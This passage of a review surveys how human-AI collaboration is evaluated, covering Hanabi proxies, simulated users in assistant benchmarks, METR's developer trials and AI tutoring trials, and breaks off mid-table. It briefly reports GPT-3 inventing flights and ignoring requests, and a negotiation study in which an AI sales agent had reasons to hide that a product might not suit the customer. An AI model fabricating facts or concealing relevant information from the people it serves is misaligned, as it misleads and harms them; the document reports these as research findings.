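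Only the second check compares individual decisions with human ones. The clones and proxies learned from the same recordings, so they could make the same errors, and players with very different styles could have the same averages. The prediction test, like the one in Minecraft, can't show what the proxy does when a strange partner's moves have created an unfamiliar situation.

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server to stop other researchers from tuning agents to them. A group must register its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. They also released only 3,079 of the human games, partly to encourage methods that need little human data. An agent trained with a clone built from the released two-player games scored 19.4 with the proxies, while one trained with a clone built from the full dataset scored 22.6. The second agent may have learned more about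 people in general from the extra data, or more about these particular proxies, and testing it with the proxies can't show which.

The table gives some of the first two-player results. Prediction error measures how badly an agent predicts people's moves, so lower is better.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Trained with a clone | 19.4 | 20 | 10.82 |
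| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 | 0 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people's moves best but was by far the worst partner. The off-belief agent, which used no human data, came first. It had also received some of the highest ratings in the 2025 study with people, so it did well in two quite different tests. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.9 over 100 games after reading a description of the conventions, but it is a language model from early 2025, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

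The scoring rule affects these results. In this benchmark, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, whereas Hu and colleagues let their teams keep the points they had earned. If a team loses its last life at 15 points in 45% of games and reaches 20 in the rest, it averages 17.75 if it keeps the points and 11 if it doesn't. Other-play's scores here therefore can't be compared directly with those from studies that let teams keep their points. The zeros probably explain why other-play's mean is so far below its median. It ranks slightly below fictitious co-play by mean score but above it by median.

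A high score with the proxies is good evidence that an agent can work with a partner who plays like the experienced users of hanab.live. It is weaker evidence about beginners, who may not know the conventions. The proxies take earlier moves within a game into account, but they don't learn from one game to the next. Siu and colleagues add that models trained on human games probably miss how a loss of trust changes a person's effort. The participants who gave up on the other-play agent are an example. The proxies also don't produce ratings. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies and with other people, then compare the scores and the experience.

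## Language-model assistants: simulated users and real users

The rules of Hanabi limit players to hints about colours and numbers. An assistant that plans trips or works through someone's symptoms has to find out through conversation what the person wants or has noticed, and the person has to make sense of its answer. To test such assistants cheaply, researchers use simulated users, which are language models prompted to play the person. Simulated users serve the same purpose as the human proxies in Overcooked, but they are usually based on a written description of the person's goal rather than on recordings of people.

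### Planning a day out with GPT-3

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied conversations that end in a joint decision. In one of their three tasks, a traveller and an assistant choose three places to visit in a city. The assistant can search a list of restaurants, parks and museums with their prices, locations and amenities. The traveller has a budget, a dislike of long journeys and preferences such as a mild one for places with Wi-Fi. Only the assistant can propose an itinerary. The traveller sees how well it fits the preferences, then accepts or rejects it. Showing the fit simulates people's sense of whether they like a plan.

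A program adds up how much the traveller would like each place, subtracts for travel, and rescales the total:

score = (value of the accepted itinerary − value of the worst one) ÷ (value of the best one − value of the worst one)

If the possible itineraries are worth between −10 and 30 points and the pair settle on one worth 20, they score 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Pairs of people averaged about 0.9 in this task.

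Thirteen participants held 77 conversations with GPT-3, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, as the assistant. These conversations were longer than those between human pairs and scored lower. When GPT-3 played both parts, the conversations were even longer and the scores lower still.

The self-play agents in Overcooked had trained with copies of themselves and usually did best with them, but nobody had trained GPT-3 to do this task with a copy of itself. In self-play, it had to play the traveller as well as the assistant, and it was bad at both. Lin and colleagues suggest that people made up for some of its failures, for example by volunteering information it hadn't asked for. So a poor self-play score can understate how useful an assistant would be to a person.

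Participants found GPT-3 frustrating, so its higher scores with people don't show that it was a good assistant. It ignored requests and, in another of the tasks, invented flights. It also sometimes kept making similar proposals, in which case the researchers told participants to accept the best one they could get.

### Conversations that people began

Lin and colleagues introduced prompted self-play to get a more informative test without recruiting more people. They took a recorded conversation between two people, kept the first half, and had GPT-3 play both parts from there. They also tried keeping three-quarters of the conversation, or everything except the final proposal.

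Comparing these versions helps to locate the problem. When the model is given the whole conversation, it only has to choose an itinerary, so a poor score means it can't turn information into a good plan. If it scores well on that version but badly when given only half the conversation, it probably has trouble getting the information.

GPT-3 had both problems in the city task. Its scores rose as the researchers kept more of the human conversation, but its final proposals were still substantially worse than those of human pairs. In the task of matching reviewers to papers, it failed regardless of how much of the conversation it had, because the last step requires a difficult calculation. In the task of coordinating two people's flights, it did well above chance, but more human conversation didn't help.

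Prompted self-play approximates a test with people better than plain self-play does, because real people wrote part of what the model responds to. But the recorded traveller was talking to a competent human assistant, so the test can't show how that traveller would have reacted to a vague question or an ignored request. Unless the researchers keep the whole conversation, the model also still plays the traveller after the part they kept.

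### Collaborative Gym: the same tasks with simulated and real users

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built shared workspaces in which a person and an AI agent can both edit a document and message each other at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the "related work" section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. In the simulated version, the language model GPT-4o played the user and had some private information about what the user wanted. In the real version, 99 people took part in 150 sessions. The table compares how an agent that also ran on GPT-4o performed in the two versions.

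| | Trip planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by the agent alone | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Finished with a simulated user | 74% | 97% | 89% |
| Finished with a real user | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality when finished, agent alone | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Quality when finished, simulated user | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Real users' joint result beat the agent's own | 86% | 66% | 74% |

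In the simulated results, the team's finished work was better than the agent's alone, but the team finished less of it in two of the tasks. If unfinished work counts as zero, the average quality for trip planning, using less rounded figures than the table, is 0.873 × 0.591 ≈ 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.735 × 0.667 ≈ 0.49 with the simulated user. By this measure, data analysis is also slightly worse with the simulated user, and only related work is better.

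With real users, every session produced a result. Shao and colleagues say participants took the initiative to make sure the work got done, which would be another case of people compensating for a weak partner. Participants may also have had more time, since the simulated sessions stopped after 30 steps and the real ones averaged about 42 actions.

The last row compares the agent working with a person to the agent working alone from the original request. This is good evidence that a person's involvement improves the agent's work, but it doesn't show that the agent improved the person's work, because nobody did the tasks without the agent. Participants also judged a result they had helped make against one they hadn't.

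The researchers also labelled what went wrong in 150 sessions with simulated users and 150 with real users, using 26 types of error. The types that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real users too (rank correlation 0.80). Communication failures occurred in 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones. Failures to account for the limits of the software or data occurred in 13% of simulated sessions and 28% of real ones, perhaps because the real version used live services such as Google Maps while the simulated one used fixed databases. The simulator would have been useful for finding things to fix, even though it was misleading about how often a team would finish.

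### Medical advice: what the person says and what they do with the answer

A medical chatbot can diagnose accurately on its own and still fail to help people. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in which members of the public used chatbots to work through written medical scenarios. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial's main result, that diagnostic accuracy was about 95% when the models read the cases directly but only about 35% when laypeople communicated with the models. Participants with chatbots did no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would, and simulated patients did better than the human participants.

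For someone to reach the right answer with a chatbot, leaving lucky guesses aside, three things have to go well:

chance of the right answer = chance that the person tells the AI enough × chance that the AI then names the condition × chance that the person then chooses it

Suppose the person gives the AI the facts it needs 70% of the time, the AI then answers correctly 90% of the time, and the person accepts that correct answer 55% of the time. The person ends up right about 35% of the time. With the same AI, a simulated patient that recites the whole case and accepts the AI's answer would be right 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but two other studies examine the first and last steps separately.

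Breda and colleagues studied what people tell the AI. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five assistants built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information with follow-up questions. Among people who had a diagnosis from a clinician, these four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. An answer counted as accurate if it included the right condition in a list of five. Accuracy did not differ significantly between following the standard questions that doctors learn and letting the AI choose its own.

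The assistant is therefore partly responsible for people's incomplete descriptions, since it can ask for more detail. A test with simulated patients who volunteer everything would hide the difference between assistants that ask questions and the one that doesn't, because they would all have the same information. However, the study measured the accuracy of the AI's list, not what people concluded from it or whether they went to a doctor.

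In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 adults in Germany a description of symptoms that a real patient had written, and asked them whether to seek emergency care, contact a doctor or treat the problem at home. Participants answered, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's.

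The researchers had typed in the symptoms themselves, so participants couldn't have left anything out. ChatGPT's advice may have been better than participants' own judgement without helping them when they read it, or it may have been wrong about as often as they were. Ada's result shows that people do use advice in this format, and Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases in an earlier study. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two systems, some complained about generic answers or felt overwhelmed by too much information. A simulated patient that simply adopts the AI's recommendation doesn't have these problems.

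### Negotiating with an AI that has its own goals

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with conversations involving 290 people. The AI's goals partly conflicted with the person's, so these were not fully joint tasks. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something, for example that a product it was selling might not suit the customer.

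GPT-4o played both sides in the simulations. The researchers varied the simulated person's extraversion and agreeableness, and also varied the AI's traits, such as its warmth and whether the other side could see parts of its reasoning. The people in the second experiment brought their own personalities. Some effects carried over and others did not:

| Effect | With simulated people | With real people |
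|---|---|---|
| Extraversion in the job negotiations | Warmer, more positive conversations | Moderately more points and better ratings |
| Agreeableness in the job negotiations | Fewer points | Little effect |
| Visible reasoning in the sales scenario | Lower truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit | Higher on all three |
| AI traits in a scenario about health and travel restrictions | Mostly positive | Mostly positive, with exceptions |

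Personality mattered most in the simulated job negotiations, but with real people the AI's traits did. A designer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that showing the AI's reasoning was unimportant in the job negotiations, or harmful in the sales scenario.

The ratings also depended on the judge. A language model rated the transcripts, and participants gave their own ratings. In the sales scenario with real people, visible reasoning raised the language model's rating of the AI's truthfulness but lowered the participants' rating. A test with real users but only a language-model judge would not have revealed this difference.

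The individual effects are uncertain. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study had little chance of finding a strong effect of that trait. Each scenario had 58 participants, split across five versions of the AI, and the analysis estimated the size and direction of effects without testing their significance. The general disagreement between the two experiments is more convincing than any single row of the table.

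### Customer-service benchmarks

Simulated users are now a standard part of benchmarks for AI agents. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

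Four models that other groups had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than real users did. The researchers think this happened because the models were bad at following the instructions for playing the customer, not because they were more realistic. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

Some of the gap between people and simulators may arise because the human participants are playing a role. A participant who overlooks the second half of the instructions fails the task even if the agent does everything the participant asks. Real customers are less likely to forget why they contacted the agent.

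Participants also disagreed with the automatic pass-or-fail grades. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successful, and a third of the passed ones to be failures or only partly successful. Neither measure is clearly right. A customer can't see the database and may believe that a refund has gone through when it hasn't, but the automatic grade may not reflect whether the customer was satisfied.

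Even when the average success rates are similar, the simulator may be wrong about individual tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this with a calibration error. They grouped tasks by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of conversations in the group × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|)

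If an assistant succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with simulated users, and on 50% of both with people, the average success rates are the same but the calibration error is 30 percentage points.

The researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. People in the United States had a similar average, 45.2%, but their results differed more from the simulated ones at some levels, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

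Part of this pattern is probably chance. Each task had only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Selecting the tasks that failed every run therefore picks up some that failed by chance. Running the selected tasks again with the simulator would show how much of the gap remains.

The simulator also matched some people better than others. The agent's success rate fell from 50.6% among speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% among speakers of African American Vernacular English, while the calibration error rose from 11.7 to 20.3 points. A single simulated customer can't represent both groups, and an average over all users would hide how much worse the service was for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

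### Why simulated users behave differently

Simulated users tend to give all their information at once, so the agent never has to work out what is missing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues give the example of a simulator that opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a customer would just say they need help with a return. According to the 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Naous and colleagues trained user models on real conversations instead of prompting an assistant to act like a user, and found that assistants did substantially worse with the trained models.

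Simulated users may even do the assistant's work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who wanted a program that draws a coloured crosshair over a video game. When the colour stopped changing, the user complained that it was "just like not updating". A simulated user with the same goal told the agent which line of code was wrong and how to fix it. That simulator's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did. An agent that is poor at finding bugs would therefore look better with this simulator than with most real users.

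Simulated users are also too forgiving. In the customer-service study, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. When something went wrong, the simulators often suggested another approach, while some people became angry. This leniency matters most when the feedback is used to decide which agent is better. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe two agents that had to make a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called both packages "perfect", although one agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only text for the user to paste into an image generator.

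Shared habits are another possible cause. The same language model often plays both the user and the assistant, and as the user it may phrase requests in the way it can most easily interpret. The evidence for this is thin. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 67.8% when GPT-4o also played the customer, 67.0% with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator affects the result, but using the same model on both sides did not give the highest score.

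Simulators can also make the task harder than a person would. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator had to work through several options, such as a list of car models for a taxi. It completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. A comparison of the two assistants would have shown a large advantage for the second, mostly because its replies made up for the simulator losing track of what it had already requested.

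Finally, each simulated conversation in a benchmark like τ-bench starts with no history between the user and the assistant. A person who uses an assistant every week learns what information to give it, which requests it gets wrong and when to give up on it. This learning could make the assistant more useful or lead the person to stop using it, and a test made of separate conversations can't measure either effect.

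### Checking a simulator against people

A simulated user needs to do more than sound like a person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made simulated users faulty in ten ways, for instance by telling them to approve broken work, change their goal or favour one agent, and then checked whether four existing sets of quality tests detected the faults. No set detected more than six, and none detected the favouritism. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. The researchers' own tests detected all ten faults, but they had designed those tests with such faults in mind. When they mixed faulty conversations with normal ones, their tests of overall behaviour couldn't detect the approval of broken work even when it affected half the conversations.

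If the simulator's purpose is to choose between assistants, researchers should check that it ranks them as people do. Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with the benchmark of that name, measures this:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators using nine agents, which make 36 pairs. The simulator that ranked the agents best had a τ of 0.67, equivalent to agreeing with the ranking from real users' reactions on 30 pairs and disagreeing on six. The simulator with the best overall score reproduced people's behaviour better but ranked the agents less accurately, with a τ of 0.44, equivalent to agreeing on about 26 pairs and disagreeing on ten. The ranking from real users also depended on a language model, which labelled their messages as satisfied or dissatisfied.

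A simulator should also fail in the same places and for the same reasons as people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares why matching conversations fail, for example because the agent wrongly insists on more proof of identity or unnecessarily passes the customer to a colleague. In one comparison, the simulator with the success rate closest to the human one had no description of the individual user. A similar success rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulator resembles particular people.

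Recordings can't show what a person would have said to a different assistant, so a simulated user's reactions are harder to check than its wording. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses this problem for programming assistants by finding moments when the real user objected to something the agent did. It then replays the session with one agent that repeats the mistake and another that avoids it. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent that avoids the mistake should need less effort from the user to finish the work.

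These checks need people who had no part in building the simulator, because a simulator tuned to one set of conversations may match only those. Tuning can also make a simulator worse. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

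They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area the benchmark covers. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result should not be used to say which agent works better for them. The tests with people also need to include different kinds of users, since a simulator that passes with one group may fail with another.

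## Randomised trials in programming and teaching

Researchers can randomly assign programmers and students to do their ordinary work with or without an AI. These participants have more at stake than volunteers who play a customer from written instructions. Unlike most of the Overcooked studies, these trials include a comparison with people working alone, and some also measure what people can do afterwards without the AI.

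### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with 16 programmers between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers had worked for about five years on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

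Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. If AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI.

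Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. The developers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, which matters because earlier field experiments counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code.

The outcome was the time a task took, including revisions after another developer had reviewed the code:

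change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed − 1

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%.

A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%. The tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the researchers corrected for this. Other estimation methods also showed a slowdown.

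The developers were better at predicting how long tasks would take than at judging the AI's effect on those times. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell a long task from a short one. Judging the AI's effect is harder because it means comparing the same task with and without AI, when only one of the two happens.

Becker and colleagues labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking and cleaning up the AI's work (9% of their time) and waiting (4%). The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew well, and they said that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project. These are plausible explanations for the slowdown, but the trial was too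 small to confirm any of them.

### Five measures of the same help

The trial is unusual in providing several measures of the same tools in the same kind of work.

| Measure | Result in the 2025 trial |
|---|---|
| AI working alone | Often got the core of a task right, but missed other requirements |
| Suggestions accepted | Fewer than 44% |
| Time | 19% longer with AI |
| Quality | Similar with and without AI |
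| Developers' own estimate | 20% less time with AI |

A study that relied on the developers' opinions would have reported that the tools saved time. One that counted lines of code would probably have reported a benefit too, because developers wrote 47% more lines, relative to a task's predicted length, when they could use AI.

The result for AI working alone comes from a preliminary test in which agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted tasks from some of the same projects. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of their attempts would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the program works, but a maintainer would send them back.

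Researchers have to check quality separately from speed because people can finish sooner by doing worse work, or take longer to do it better. In this trial, developers spent about as long on revisions after review in both conditions, and the code they submitted looked similar, so the extra time they took with AI doesn't seem to have produced better code. It may have made the work easier, since some developers said that using AI took less effort.

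In a company, one person's use of AI can create extra work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Timing only the person who uses the AI would miss this extra work. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the study can't establish causes as firmly as a randomised trial.

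### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the data had become unreliable, mainly because more and more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI.

Among the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

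Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour alone. AI cuts the time for three of them by 80% and for the other seven by 5%, so across all ten it saves

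(3 × 80% + 7 × 5%) ÷ 10 = 27.5%

If the developer submits only the other seven, the measured saving will be 5%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

Lower pay may also have kept people away, since METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. Agents made the outcome harder to measure because a developer could start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it ran, so it was unclear what counted as time spent on the first task.

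METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to give up AI for a while. Setting fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the developers would no longer be doing their own work. A trial could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then hold back fewer tasks, but keen AI users would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

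Surveys can reach people who would never agree to work without AI, but they depend on people's own estimates of AI's effect, the sort that were wrong in 2025. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that would take a long time to build by hand but adds little to the project.

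METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven respondents put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### How far the 2025 result still applies

The 19% slowdown applies to experienced people who used the tools of early 2025 on large projects they knew well, and is not a reasonable estimate for the agents of late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks AI can complete alone by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, the best models completed half of the tasks that would take about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, while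 the tasks in the 2025 trial averaged two hours.

However, these figures can't be converted into a speedup for a person. A program can check the answers to the newer tasks, but the 2025 agents often failed on requirements that such checks can miss. A person also has to explain the task and review the result, and both may take longer as the task grows.

The second trial covered tools only up to late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers newer ones, used inside a company that builds them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations, so outsiders can't use the assessment to work out how much faster a typical developer now is.

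The gap between developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times is still relevant, although it came from 16 people and today's users may not misjudge the effect by the same 39 percentage points. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both beliefs and measured times from the same developers, so nobody yet has a good way to correct a claimed threefold speedup.

### What acceptance rates show

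Many coding assistants suggest the next few words or lines, and the share that users accept is easy to record. Developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted only about a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025).

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant designed to preserve the user's options. Empowerment here means how much a person's choices can affect what happens next. The model was trained to continue only while it could confidently predict what the user would type, leaving less predictable decisions to the user. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

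| | Trained to empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per user | 208 | 333 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Accepted suggestions per user | About 17 | About 21 |
| Suggestions not accepted per user | About 191 | About 312 |

People accepted a larger share of the empowering assistant's suggestions but accepted fewer in total. The main difference was that it gave them about 120 fewer unwanted suggestions. When asked which assistant they would enjoy using more, 14 of the 18 (78%) chose the empowering one (p = .015).

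A designer can raise the acceptance rate by having an assistant show only suggestions in which it has very high confidence. That may be an improvement, and these participants seem to have felt it was, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they finished sooner or wrote better programs.

Developers may also accept a suggestion and then rewrite much of it. Most developers in the 2025 trial reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code. Even output that needs little editing may not save time. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults, who said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Yet they reported saving time on only 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those in which it did most or all of it.

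### Doing well with the AI and without it

Someone can finish a task with an AI and learn little from it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test. People who used the AI for explanations instead of having it do the work were an exception, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may have been keener to learn from the start.

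A programmer with a deadline might accept that loss, but for a student it defeats the purpose of studying. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that guided students like a tutor avoided this harm. The number of practice problems solved is a kind of team score, because it doesn't separate the student's work from the AI's.

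### Sierra Leone: assignment and hours of use

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to spend half of their maths lessons over eight weeks with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with guiding questions and rarely gives solutions. In each lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had learned. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests before and after the trial.

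Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others at the end, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. With only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already strong gained most. The reported trend implies a gain of roughly 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.06 for a student who began one below. The lessons combined Gemini with pair work and a new lesson structure, so the trial can't separate out Gemini's effect.

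The 0.26 is the effect of assignment, also called the intention-to-treat effect. It counts every student in the Gemini classes, including those who missed most of the sessions. Google also estimates the effect of completing at least 12 hours, as 69% of those students did, at 0.38. The calculation is roughly

effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ (share using it when assigned − share using it when not assigned)

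With no use in the other classes, this gives 0.258 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.37. This calculation assumes that assignment helped only the students who reached 12 hours. If a student who did ten hours also learned something, that gain is counted as part of the effect on students who did more. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 per hour implies an effect of about 0.19 for exactly 12 hours, half as large. The two estimates differ because many students did well over 12 hours and others did some but fewer, so 0.38 overestimates the effect of 12 hours.

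Comparing heavy users with light users would be even less reliable, because keen students are likely to use a tutor more and would probably learn more than other students if nobody had one.

### Tennessee: a tutor that students seldom asked

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee with students who were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these students practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available alongside the exercises. In the other grades, students continued their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

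Assignment raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 more minutes a week, but they seldom used the tutor. In the second year, 96% messaged it at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

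The researchers also estimate that a full year of active participation raised scores by 0.14. Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" this number. Khan Academy had no part in designing the trial. The figure is relevant to a student who will stay in the programme all year, but a school district deciding whether to adopt the programme needs the effect of assignment, because some students will leave as they improve and others will practise very little.

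Neither figure measures the effect of the tutor. A student could participate fully by practising on Khan Academy without writing to Khanmigo. Assignment changed the software, the amount of practice and access to the tutor at once, so dividing the effect of assignment by the share of students who used the tutor would attribute the benefits of extra practice to the AI. Isolating the tutor's effect would require another group that used Khan Academy without it. Oreopoulos and Low instead compare their results with earlier estimates for Khan Academy alone, and find similar gains per hour of practice. They also describe a short experiment in the same district that randomised access to an AI tutor. The tutor improved students' accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

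Students may not use an AI tutor even when time is set aside for it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which nearly half of the elementary students who were supposed to use an AI literacy platform by themselves never did. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding human tutors to encourage students raised use by one to four minutes a week, but achievement did not improve.

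### University grades and supervised exams

Final university grades can include homework and participation as well as exams, which makes them hard to interpret as a measure of learning. If students with access to an AI tutor get lower grades than students without it, they may have understood less, or they may only have done less of the coursework. If they get higher grades, the AI may have done some of their homework.

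Supervised exams give a clearer measure of what students can do alone. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used them in a trial with 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and students' exam results improved. Course evaluations and records of student activity showed no change, so researchers relying only on those measures would have missed the improvement in learning.

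## How study design shapes the answer

The table sets ten of the studies with human participants side by side as experiments.

| Study and partner tested | Comparison | Participants | Time together | Main measure | Record of the person's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues: clone-trained cook | Two other agents, recorded human pairs | 60 | One 400-timestep round in each of five kitchens | Team score | None |
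| Li and colleagues: COLE | One of four other agents | 130 | One minute per agent in each of five kitchens | Team score, ratings | None |
| Yu and colleagues: hidden-utility cook | Three other agents | 60 | Free play, then six rounds per agent | Team score, rankings | Agents' actions only |
| Biswas and colleagues: four cooks | One another | 36 | 16 one-minute rounds in all | Handovers, team score | Handovers only |
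| Zhang and colleagues: combined agent | Five other agents | 73 | One 200-timestep round per agent | Team score, ratings | Ratings of frustration and obstruction |
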